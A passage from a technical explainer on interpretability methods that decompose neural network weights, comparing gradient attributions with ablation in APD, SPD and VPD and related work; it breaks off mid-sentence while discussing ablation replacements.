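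- On photographs, they penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. At high noise levels, the resulting network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one, whereas the penalty on plain gradients gave no such improvement. Accuracy on images without noise fell from 93% to 85%.
- To predict how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, they encouraged related genes to have similar attributions. This improved the predictions significantly. The same penalty on plain gradients did not, and neither did a version with randomly chosen relations between genes.
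- To predict whether patients would survive ten years, they encouraged a few measurements to account for most of the attribution. Trained on only 100 patients, the networks were more accurate and relied on fewer features than those with other penalties, on average over 200 repetitions.

A separate benchmark on artificial data compared the attribution methods by masking features. One test kept the features with the most positive attributions and replaced the rest with their averages. Expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. Plain gradients did much better in the tests that ignored signs, scoring 0.84 in one of them against 0.59 for a random ranking. This is probably because the sign of a gradient shows whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased, not whether the feature's present value raises the output.

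These masking tests used ordinary networks, so they don't establish that expected gradients remain accurate once a network has been trained to minimise a function of them. The results with noise and new patients are good evidence that the penalties changed the networks' behaviour, but Erion and colleagues did not check the new attributions by ablating features in the networks trained with the penalties.

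Like integrated gradients, expected gradients are complete, meaning they add up to the output minus the average output over the training data. This probably makes them harder to game, because a network can't make them all small without making its outputs nearly constant. Training therefore has to redistribute importance among the features. The attributions in APD also have a fixed total, ∇f · θ, but it can be far from any actual change in the output.

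### Sparse derivatives between two autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero on any input, and then rebuilds the activations from them. The latents are often easier to interpret than neurons, but a few active latents before a layer and a few after it can still have a tangle of connections between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs, and penalised the connections directly. Their loss is the reconstruction error of both autoencoders plus

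(λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where k is the number of active latents and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian.

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every word. But only 32 latents on each side are active, so at most 1,024 entries matter. The researchers derived a formula for computing these with three matrix multiplications. In a small model, training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty took 72 minutes. One ordinary autoencoder took 33 minutes, so a pair would take about 66, and the penalty added less than 10%.

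The Jacobians became much sparser, while the reconstructions were only slightly worse and the latents about as interpretable as before. The penalty produced much less sparsity when Farnik and colleagues applied it to a language model with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity in the trained model reflects some structure learned in training.

This method minimises the gradient directly, as the penalty version of APD does, so it could fail in the same ways. The main reason to trust the result is that the function from input latents to output latents turned out to be nearly linear, so a zero in the Jacobian means there is hardly any connection. This near-linearity is better evidence than the sparsity, because the loss rewards sparsity directly.

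Rescaling is another possible loophole. If training halves all the output latents and doubles the weights that turn them back into activations, the reconstruction stays the same and every derivative halves. Farnik and colleagues report sparsity as the number of derivatives above a fixed threshold, so this number can fall without any change in the connections. Fixing the lengths of those weight vectors would prevent this.

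### Reconstructing gradients instead of shrinking them

In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced local loss landscape decomposition, another method for splitting up a network's weights, which uses gradients in a third way. It looks for low-rank directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to rebuild the gradient for any one input. The loss behind that gradient compares the network's output for the input with a reference output, because comparing the output with itself would give a gradient of zero, for the reason described earlier.

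The method therefore has to reproduce the gradients as data. The network is fixed, so training can't improve the result by shrinking or moving the gradients. Errors in the gradients can still carry over to the result, because a saturated mechanism contributes little to them and the method can miss it. Chrisman and colleagues recovered the known parts of toy networks almost perfectly. They also changed the weights along the directions they found and checked whether the outputs changed mainly on the relevant inputs. This tests whether the directions are specific, but it doesn't remove a whole mechanism as an ablation would.

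### Selecting by gradient and training on something else

The closest parallel to the top-k version of APD is the gradient sparse autoencoder, from Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*. An ordinary top-k autoencoder keeps the k latents with the largest values. This version keeps those with the largest

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L|,

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the activations, and ∇L is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss. The second term is β times the estimated effect of switching the latent off. Training still minimises only the reconstruction error. Olmo and colleagues report that putting these gradients into the loss tends to be unstable and expensive, which agrees with the experience of Braun and colleagues.

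They set β to 100,000, but the average slope along a latent's direction was only about 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the second term was typically only two or three times as large as the first. When they made β too large, both the reconstructions and the language model's predictions got worse. A latent's value therefore seems to be a useful safeguard, which APD lacks because it ranks components by attribution alone.

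In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations with the new autoencoders' reconstructions harmed predictions slightly less than using those from ordinary top-k autoencoders. The new autoencoders also had fewer dead latents (34% instead of 43% with 32 active at a time). Three people who rated samples without knowing their source found the two kinds of latent similarly interpretable.

In the most useful test, Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations and measured how the probabilities of the words most associated with it changed. On average, the increase was over five times as large as for ordinary latents, with smaller increases for other words. Most of the difference came from having fewer latents that did almost nothing, rather than from directions with unnaturally strong effects, since the strongest latents of both kinds had similar effects.

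This shows that the gradient helped find directions with real effects, though it doesn't test what happens when a latent is removed. Olmo and colleagues also warn that a language model's output may barely respond to small changes around its usual activations but respond strongly to larger ones. There, the gradient would be small even for an important latent, so the autoencoder would be less likely to select it.

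## How do later methods train on ablations instead?

Researchers working on APD already had a test that did not depend on gradient estimates. They removed random amounts of the components an input didn't need and checked whether the output changed. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, suggested training on an early version of this test instead of only using it to check results. His suggestion became Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025.

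### Subcomponents and random masks

SPD splits each weight matrix W separately into C subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads from the incoming activations, and U_c is the direction it writes. C can be larger than the number of rows or columns, so SPD can find more mechanisms than the matrix has dimensions. Subcomponents also use much less memory than APD's components, each of which is as large as the whole network. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, so 3,072 subcomponents use only five times as much memory as the matrix.

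For every input, SPD predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. When g_c is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent completely without changing the output, and when g_c is 0.95, it should be possible to remove up to 5% of it. Causal importance therefore describes how much of a subcomponent can be ablated without changing the output, whereas an attribution estimates how much the ablation would change the output. Each subcomponent has its own small network to predict g_c, whose only input is V_c · a, the dot product of the subcomponent's input direction V_c and the incoming activations a.

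SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and computes a mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.

It multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and runs the network with the resulting weights. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD.
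- The stochastic reconstruction loss is the difference between the output with masks and the target network's output.
- The layerwise reconstruction loss is the same difference with masks on only one matrix at a time, which makes it less noisy.
- The importance penalty is the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents. Without it, SPD could predict an importance of 1 for everything and never ablate anything.

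SPD has no k and no simplicity loss. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw of the masks per training step was enough.

Unlike a penalty on attributions, the importance penalty doesn't reward splitting a subcomponent into two identical halves. Under an attribution penalty with p = 2, splitting a component with an attribution of 1 into two halves with attributions of 0.5 lowers the total penalty from 1 to 0.5. But if the output depends on all of a subcomponent, it depends on both halves after a split. Each half then has an importance of 1, so the importance penalty rises from 1 to 2.

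### One training step

Suppose a network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, where subcomponent A holds the weight 2 and B holds the weight 3. On the input (1, 0) the output is 2, so the network needs only A. SPD starts with importances of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, which wrongly ranks B above A. The table shows one step with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, p = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted importance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
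| Random number | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mask | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Slope of the reconstruction loss | −1.6 | 0 |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New importance | 0.35 | 0.79 |

With these masks the output is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 instead of 2, so the squared error is 0.64. Raising A's importance would reduce the reconstruction loss by more than it would increase the penalty, so the training step raises it. B's mask has no effect on the output, so only the penalty acts on B, and its importance falls slowly. With the same random numbers, the error after this step is 0.42. If we average over many random draws, A's importance settles at 0.96 and B's at 0. A smaller penalty would bring A's importance closer to 1.

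This example adjusts the importances directly, but SPD adjusts the small networks that predict them, so a correction on one input carries over to similar inputs. SPD also adjusts the subcomponents. Here the output is too low, so the reconstruction loss pushes A's weight above 2, and the faithfulness loss pulls it back.

Each subcomponent's importance has to stay between 0 and 1. A hard limit at 0 would leave no gradient to raise an importance that had wrongly fallen to 0, so Bushnaq and colleagues give the limit a slope of 0.01, which lets the importance recover.

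### Gradient attributions inside the loss

SPD still trains by gradient descent, and Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one can think of it as learning to predict attributions. They don't derive the connection, but it follows from their formulas. Write P_c for subcomponent c as a vector in the space of all the weights, and θ(m) for the weights with the masks applied. The derivative of output o with respect to one mask is

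∂f_o/∂m_c = ∇f_o(x, θ(m)) · P_c.

This is the same gradient attribution that APD uses, except that SPD takes the gradient at partly ablated weights. If every mask is 1 and the subcomponents add up to the network's weights, the two are identical. With a squared error as the reconstruction loss L, the derivative that SPD trains on is

∂L/∂m_c = 2 Σₒ [fₒ(x, θ(m)) − fₒ(x, θ)] · (∇fₒ(x, θ(m)) · P_c).

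The term in square brackets is the change in the output that the ablation caused, which SPD measures by running the network. The derivative therefore weights each attribution by a measured error. If the ablation changes nothing, the derivative is zero, however large the attributions are.

In the saturated sigmoid example from earlier, the network computes σ(10) = 0.99995, and a single subcomponent supplies the whole weight of 10. Removing that subcomponent lowers the output to 0.5.

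| Mask | Output | Attribution at this mask | Squared error | Slope of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 0.00004 | −0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0.881 | 1.05 | 0.014 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 1.97 | 0.072 | −1.06 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

APD would use only the attribution in the first row. SPD samples masks from the whole range, and the loss has a steep slope at the lower values.

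Averaging over the random draws makes the connection to ablation exact. If the other masks stay fixed and g_c is 0, integration by parts gives

average of ∂L/∂g_c = (average loss over all strengths of c) − (loss with c removed).

The right-hand side contains no derivatives, so the first-order approximation introduces no error into the average. Here the average is 0.019 − 0.250 = −0.231, which strongly pushes the importance up. With the penalty coefficient of 0.003 that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest network, the importance would settle at about 0.3. This is reasonable, because the output is still 0.95 after removing 70% of the subcomponent.

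Saturation still makes training noisier. If the weight were 100 instead of 10, only masks below about 0.04 would have much effect on the output, so about 96% of draws would provide almost no information, but the average push would still be about −0.25. This noise averages out over many steps, whereas in APD saturation causes the same underestimate every time.

Integrated gradients also average attributions over partly ablated weights. If only one subcomponent's mask varies, that subcomponent's average attribution in SPD equals the integrated gradient along its own path, which is the exact effect of removing it. When several masks vary at once, the averages have the same halving problem as integrated gradients along a shared path. In the network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3, each weight's average attribution is 3 instead of 6 when both importances are 0.

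In SPD this does little harm, because the importance doesn't have to equal the average attribution. The average squared error in this network is 22 when both importances are 0, 12 when one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. Training therefore raises both importances until the penalty balances the remaining error. An attribution that is half the right size may slow training, but it doesn't change where the loss is lowest.

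Random masks can also reveal redundancy, which ablating one subcomponent at a time misses. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the output, some masks will weaken both, and the resulting error will show that at least one of them is needed.

SPD also avoids APD's separate backward pass for each output. It can compare all the outputs with a single number because it measures the difference after an ablation, where the slope is no longer zero. It runs the network once with all the masks and once more for each matrix.

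### What SPD recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on APD's trained toy models and on harder versions of them. In the superposition networks, the subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 in every case, and were almost exactly the same length. The table gives their average length relative to the true columns.

| Superposition network | APD | SPD |
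|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with an extra identity matrix | Did not find the columns | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with an extra identity matrix | Did not find the columns | 1.031 |

In the smaller network, the extra identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, has rank two, so the correct decomposition has two subcomponents for that matrix and five for the columns. SPD started with 20 subcomponents per matrix and found these seven, while the rest shrank to almost nothing.

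In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, so the team concluded that APD had incorrectly divided that matrix by function. SPD also decomposed a version with three layers of neurons and 102 functions, although APD had worked poorly at that depth.

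These results still required some tuning of the importance penalty. If it was too small, several subcomponents became active for each function, and if it was too large, SPD split the output matrix by function, much as APD had. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting came from the small slope below 0, which had allowed slightly negative masks. The splitting largely disappeared when they kept the slope for the gradient but stopped the masks from going below 0.

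Replacing the attributions has not made training reliable from every starting point. The results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random starting values, though the superposition results did not. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that some starting points are unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents also used the neurons slightly too strongly, which the team could not explain.

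### Adversarial masks

SPD had trouble with language models. Random masks rarely come close to the most damaging ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition could do well on random masks while other permitted masks made its output worse than random guessing. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds a second set, which an optimiser adjusts to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

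Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of the subcomponents are unnecessary for a given input, and that removing any one of them raises the output by 0.01 for half of them and lowers it by 0.01 for the other half. With random masks, these shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 in the first half raises it by 5.

This is a serious defect if the same 500 subcomponents shift the output upwards on many inputs, because removing them would damage the network's behaviour broadly and the decomposition is wrong to mark them as unneeded. If it is a different 500 on every input, the effect is harmless noise, since nobody is likely to remove exactly that set by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise only the first case, so VPD keeps its adversarial masks from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step, rather than searching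 for new ones from scratch on each text. Masks that exploit the noise in one text should therefore do little damage on the next. For evaluation, the researchers use the same mask for all the texts in a batch.

The optimiser chooses these masks by following ∂L/∂m_c, so it too relies on gradient attributions. In the sigmoid example, a search starting from a mask of 1 would not move, because the slope there is zero. An inaccurate gradient can therefore make the search miss a damaging ablation, but the loss for the masks it does choose is still a real measurement. The random masks can catch some of the ablations that the search misses.

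VPD also adds a frequency penalty, because a matrix of rank one can still do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is important at 8 positions in a text, 4 for each job, the ordinary importance penalty is 8 whether it stays whole or splits in two. For each subcomponent, the new penalty is proportional to

s_c · log₂(1 + s_c),

where s_c is the sum of g_c^p over all the positions in the batch. In this example the formula gives 25.4 for one subcomponent and 18.6 for two, so training now has a reason to separate the jobs.

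### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on the 67-million-parameter language model mentioned earlier. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices, which contain more than half of the model's parameters. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 live subcomponents are active at each position. That is between eight and nine per matrix, although the matrices can have a rank of up to 768.

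With all the subcomponents at full strength, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With random masks it was 2.84, lower than the 2.94 reported earlier for the marked subcomponents alone, presumably because random masks leave the other subcomponents partly active.

Predicting importance became a much larger task. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) pointed out that SPD's small networks can't take context into account. In "by the river bank, the bank manager", these networks would have to give both instances of "bank" the same importance if the activations were the same, even if only one mattered for the next word. Christensen and Riggs therefore made importance depend on the rest of the sequence. VPD goes further and predicts all the importances with a single transformer that reads activations from every layer and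 position. The dimensions in the VPD paper imply that this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study.

Different random seeds led to quite different subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions subcomponents read from and 0.48 for the directions they write to, compared with 0.13 before training. The details of any one decomposition therefore depend partly on chance. This may not be a failure, because the researchers are not sure that a network has only one correct decomposition.

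### Gradient attributions as a readout

Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradient attributions for their graphs of how subcomponents influence one another, which they draw after training. The activation a_c of a subcomponent is V_c · a, the strength with which it reads the incoming activations. The attribution from a source c′ to a target c is

attribution(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)\* · a_c′ · g_c′.

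The asterisk means the backward pass stops at every subcomponent except the source, so the result covers only direct effects. The first two factors estimate how much the target's activation would change if the source's activation were zero. The third factor removes sources that are unimportant for the input, so an incorrect importance value can hide a real connection.

In one example, the prompt contains an opening angle bracket and a short list, and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The two subcomponents with the largest attributions to this prediction were in the third and fourth MLP layers. Ablating them one at a time lowered the probability to 0.243 and 0.158, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.32 and 1.86, which add up to 3.19 (before rounding), close to the joint drop of 3.22. Both subcomponents clearly matter and they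 hardly interact on this prompt, but a prompt with strong interactions would be a harder test of the attributions.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these attributions underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax. More broadly, they object that an attribution measures how strongly one subcomponent influences another but doesn't describe the function that connects them. Nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone, so they regard their explanations as incomplete. They also roughly measured how often subcomponents in the MLP layers act strongly on the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs in the first layer interacted little, which is encouraging for a method that ignores interactions, but the second layer had many strong interactions.

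### Newer methods

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation VPD needs by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. One catch-all component per matrix holds everything else. On the chosen inputs, an adversarial optimiser ablates the catch-all components, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without them. On other text, the catch-all components stay at full strength. On CSS code, which styles web pages, the method found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

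They also used it on a 12-layer model, to find how the model completes two standard lines of Python code with the abbreviations "np" and "pd". Ablating the subcomponents specific to one completion removed that completion and had almost no effect on other text. Swapping the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write made the model exchange the two abbreviations. Training had not optimised for this swap, so its success is good evidence that these subcomponents do what they appear to do. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey call such short memorised sequences a relatively easy case.

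*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) replaces ablation losses with a method that trains subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the later layers. The method brings back APD's batch top-k selection, but ranks learned features of the activations by their strength instead of ranking components by gradient attribution. The paper applies it to one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B.

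To test whether the subcomponents were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than guessing. VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so its settings may explain part of the gap. Adding the local loss to VPD improved its results, but their method still did better.

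This is evidence that a local training signal helps in deeper models, but the test measures whether subcomponents are easy to interpret, not whether they are the original network's mechanisms. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's ablation and faithfulness losses had mixed or negative effects, and left them out. Their subcomponents therefore don't have to add up to the original weights, and training only tests removing all the unselected ones at once. Specialist components unrelated to the original mechanisms, like those Braun and colleagues warned about, could also meet these requirements.

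## How much of the improvement came from dropping attribution?

SPD recovers the parts of toy networks more accurately than APD and with less tuning, but attribution is only one of at least five differences between the two methods. No published experiment seems to have changed only APD's attribution method, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from dropping attribution. For most of APD's specific errors, though, there is better evidence for a cause other than attribution.

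### What changed between the two methods

| Change in SPD | Argument of Bushnaq and colleagues | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No k to choose | APD was very sensitive to k, which nobody would know in advance for a real network | APD merged functions when k was low and spread them out when it was high |
| Gradients reach nearly every subcomponent | Top-k selection changes abruptly, which tends to make training unstable | Many APD components died, but sparse autoencoders lose parts too |
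| No simplicity loss | The loss shrinks components and works against faithfulness | The shrinkage is almost absent in SPD |
| Rank-one parts | They save memory and computation | APD improved with rank-one components while still using attributions |
| No gradient attributions | Systematic errors train the wrong components | One informal comparison found little difference |

Bushnaq and colleagues present four of these changes, all except the rank-one parts, as possible reasons why SPD is more robust, but they don't test them separately. They argue that systematic errors in attributions bias the training gradient.

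SPD still has a setting to tune, the coefficient of its importance penalty, but the team found that its exact value matters much less than that of k. They explain that in an idealised case, where training has no noise and unneeded parts have no effect on the output, any coefficient slightly above zero would make the right decomposition the best one. APD has no such tolerance for a wrong k, which forces it to make the wrong number of selections.

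"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" argues that SPD's gradients help it recover from mistakes. APD's minimality loss can't correct a component that it leaves out. SPD gives even a subcomponent with an importance of zero a random mask, which is almost never exactly zero, so the loss can still update that subcomponent.

The two methods also use ablation differently. APD already removes components in its second run, and Goodfire counts it among the ablation-based methods. But for each input, APD tries only one ablation, which completely removes every unselected component. SPD tries random combinations at random strengths, and this stricter test could have improved the results even if all of APD's attributions had been exact.

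These changes are hard to separate because SPD's learned importances replace both the ranking and k. Attributions have no natural cutoff between needed and unneeded components, so putting them back into SPD would also require bringing back k or choosing a threshold.

### Rank-one components with attributions still in place

The best evidence for another cause comes from an appendix to the APD paper. In the network that computes 100 functions with two layers of neurons, some of APD's components held two functions, and some functions were spread over several components. Braun and colleagues ran APD again with each component limited to rank one in each weight matrix, but kept k at 1.28 and still selected components by gradient attribution. No component then held two complete functions, and the spreading almost disappeared.

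The rank-one limit prevents merging whichever components APD selects. Suppose one input feeds neurons 1 and 2, and another feeds neurons 3 and 4. The weights for both inputs form a matrix with two independent columns, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so its rank is two. A rank-one matrix can't hold both functions because it has to send both inputs to the same neurons in the same proportions.

Most of these errors could therefore be avoided without accurate attributions. But inaccurate attributions may still have contributed to the errors in the original runs. A wrongly selected component with no spare rank can't absorb much of another component's function, so the rank limit may have reduced the damage from bad selections. Braun and colleagues describe the improvement only briefly, and they don't test whether adding more accurate attributions to the rank limit would improve the results further.

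### One output matrix or a hundred pieces?

Rank-one APD is also limited in how it can represent the matrix leading out of the neurons. In the one-layer network, APD divided this matrix into about 100 pieces, whereas SPD found a single part of rank 50. Rank-one APD had to split that part because each of its components is limited to rank one.

Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure which answer to expect, but they now think SPD's answer is right and that APD's came from a poor choice of k. They add that SPD reproduces the network's use of its neurons more closely, and that its components don't partly hold a second function. The single output part also seems to fit a mathematical theory of such networks that was unpublished when they wrote.

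Suppose a neuron serves two functions, A and B, and writes 0.6 to the output for each. When only A's input is active, the neuron writes the wanted 0.6 to A's output and an unwanted 0.6 to B's. A decomposition can keep the neuron's output weights whole, as (0.6, 0.6), or split them into (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), which add up to the original weights. After splitting, the piece for A gives the right value for A but leaves out the leak to B. Splitting is therefore a mistake if the decomposition has to reproduce such leaks, but may be acceptable if it doesn't.

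Apart from any effect of attributions, APD's simplicity loss favors splitting the output matrix by function. On an input with one active function, selecting the whole matrix adds a rank of 50 to the loss, while selecting one function's piece adds a rank of 1. SPD, which doesn't use attributions, also split the matrix by function when its importance penalty was too large.

Attributions may still have contributed. The first-order estimate counts a component twice if it spans the matrices leading into and out of the neurons, so APD would rank it above two separate parts that each have the same true effect. This error would make no difference if APD could select enough components to cover everything needed for the input.

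### Shrinkage and interference

APD's components were also too short, and here the simplicity loss is enough to explain the error. Suppose a component should produce an output of 1 but has only a fraction s of its proper strength. With a simplicity coefficient α and a power of 1, the loss is

(1 − s)² + αs,

which is lowest at s = 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, the component settles at 90% of its proper length. This happens even if APD selects it correctly every time. The faithfulness loss then requires other components to supply the missing 10%.

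SPD penalises the importance of a subcomponent instead of the size of its weights, so the subcomponent can keep its full length. In the network that computes 100 functions, Braun and colleagues blame much of the shrinkage on surplus selections, a problem with k that spreads a function over several components.

The superposition networks are the best place to compare the two methods because nobody disputes what their correct parts are. APD's components pointed within about five degrees of the true columns, and the larger error was in their length. Most of SPD's accuracy gain there can therefore be explained without attributions.

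Braun and colleagues suspected that interference between features made APD brittle in very small networks. If five columns of equal length point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring columns have a cosine similarity of 0.31. A fully active feature then sends 31% of its signal to each neighbour before the bias and the ReLU filter it out. But SPD consistently found the right columns from different random starts in a network with the same design. So interference alone can't explain APD's failures, though it may have made bad selections more likely.

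### Has anyone exchanged only the attributions?

The closest thing to a test is a remark in the comments under Apollo Research's announcement of APD. One of the researchers said that earlier versions had computed attributions by ablating components one at a time, and that the team had not noticed much of a difference from gradient attributions. The comparison was mostly on the hand-coded network.

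The remark is informative because APD was particularly hard to train on that network. If exact ablations didn't help there, the gradient's inaccuracy was probably not the main problem. However, the researcher gave no numbers and didn't make clear whether "difference" refers to the attributions or to the final components. Ablating one component at a time also misses redundant pairs, so both versions may have failed for the same reason. Bushnaq and colleagues report no SPD result on the hand-coded network for comparison.

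The team still thought they needed to replace attributions. In the announcement, their first proposal for making APD more stable was to use trained masks instead, an idea that became SPD's learned importances.

One published result, however, shows that changing the selection signal can determine whether APD succeeds. On the superposition network with five features, APD worked only when it took its attributions from the network formed by the components. But both versions used the same first-order estimate, so this doesn't show that a more accurate estimate would have helped.

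Goodfire later grouped the subcomponents from 20 finished SPD and VPD decompositions into larger components and compared the groups with the known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping by which subcomponents are active together scored 0.99, and grouping by output gradients scored −0.01. Gradients were useless for grouping, but the subcomponents had already been trained, so this comparison didn't test gradients as a training signal.

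### The missing control experiment

The superposition network with five features would allow a clean test. With five components, there are only 2⁵ = 32 choices of which to keep, so testing them all on a batch of 2,048 inputs takes 65,536 runs of the network. Its weight matrix has only ten entries, so a researcher could do this at every training step.

The experiment would train several copies of APD from the same random components, with the same data, k and loss coefficients. Only the number used to rank the components would differ:

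- the gradient attribution
- the exact effect of removing the component alone
- the average effect of removing it, over all 16 combinations of the other four components
- a random number, as a baseline.

The average over combinations would detect redundancy. If either of two components is enough to produce an output of 1, removing one has no effect when the other is present and lowers the output by 1 when the other is absent, so each gets an average of 0.5.

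Early in training, the components don't yet add up to the target network, so it matters which network we remove them from. The experiment should cover removal from both the target network and the one formed by the components, since whether APD worked in this case depended on that choice.

The main result would be the range of settings and random starts for which each version finds the true columns. If exact effects worked over a much wider range than gradients, inaccurate attributions would be an important cause of APD's fragility. If all the versions except the random one failed at the same settings, the fragility would have another cause. Repeating the test with rank-one components would show whether attribution errors matter only when components have enough capacity to represent extra functions.

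The researcher should also record how often the rankings disagree, starting from the first step, because they may agree by the end even if the gradient did damage earlier. For example, in the regular pentagon with columns of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, when only the first feature is active, at a value of 1, removing its column lowers the first output from 0.69 to 0. The gradient estimate is 2, almost three times too large. But the gradient still ranks that column highest, because the effect and the estimate are both zero for the other four columns.

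The experiment can't test for errors that grow with depth on this network alone, so it would need a second part on the network with two layers of neurons. That network has 200 components, which is far too many to run every combination, but removing each one alone on 2,048 inputs takes 409,600 runs per step. That is feasible for a network of this size, at least for part of the training.

### What is the correct decomposition?

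It is unclear what should count as success for that second part. APD's designers introduced the one-layer version as a network that computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) disputes this.

The obvious way to use 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network has a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were shared among functions.

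Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the path that carries the inputs past the neurons. Each input travels along a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions are not quite perpendicular (a typical overlap is about 0.03), so every input leaks a little into the outputs of the others. In effect, the neurons learn to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M corrects for the leaks. When the researchers removed M, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices for M, the advantage grew as the entries got larger, up to a typical size of about 0.03. They also took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, and its advantage vanished immediately. M was therefore part of what the network had learned to compute, and had not merely helped training find a better way to compute the functions.

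Bhagat and colleagues have not fully worked out how the network operates, but their results undermine the assumption that its true parts are 100 separate functions. SPD's 100 subcomponents in the input matrix are also weaker evidence for that assumption than they seem, because the inputs lie along 100 independent directions. We can therefore always divide the matrix into 100 rank-one pieces, one per input, whatever the neurons compute. The networks with two and three layers of neurons have the same kind of path around the neurons, so they probably have the same problem.

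Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a better test network in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the path around the neurons and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more. If half the functions have an error of 1 and the rest have none, the average fourth power is 0.5, compared with 0.24 if every function has an error of 0.7. The average squares are almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.49.

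The resulting network computes all 100 functions about equally well. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activations produced by one input onto the neurons belonging to another, and the strongest output was always the second input's. Given the list of which neurons belong to which input, they could describe the weights with three numbers and get a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. Computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gives a loss 28 times as high. They plan to test APD and SPD on this network but have not yet reported results.

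Even here, the right way to decompose the output matrix is debatable. The matrix is very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix (the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix), which suggests treating it as a single part. But each output also reads mainly from its own five to seven neurons, which suggests 100 parts, and neurons shared between outputs cause leakage between them, as in the example with A and B. Researchers would have to decide how much of this leakage a decomposition should reproduce before scoring it.

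## Can ablation mislead as well?

So far, ablation has been the standard for judging gradient estimates. An ablation measures a real change in a network's output, but the size of that change depends on which part a researcher removes, what replaces it and which other parts stay intact. Two correct measurements of the same part's importance can therefore differ.

### What replaces an activation?

When researchers ablate part of a network, they must replace its activation with another value, because the later layers still need an input. They commonly use zero, the part's average activation over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its activation on one other input (resample ablation, also called activation patching).

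Suppose that an attention head outputs 11 when the right answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", both equally often, and that the model's output moves by the same amount as the head's. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the effect of ablating the head depends on the replacement:

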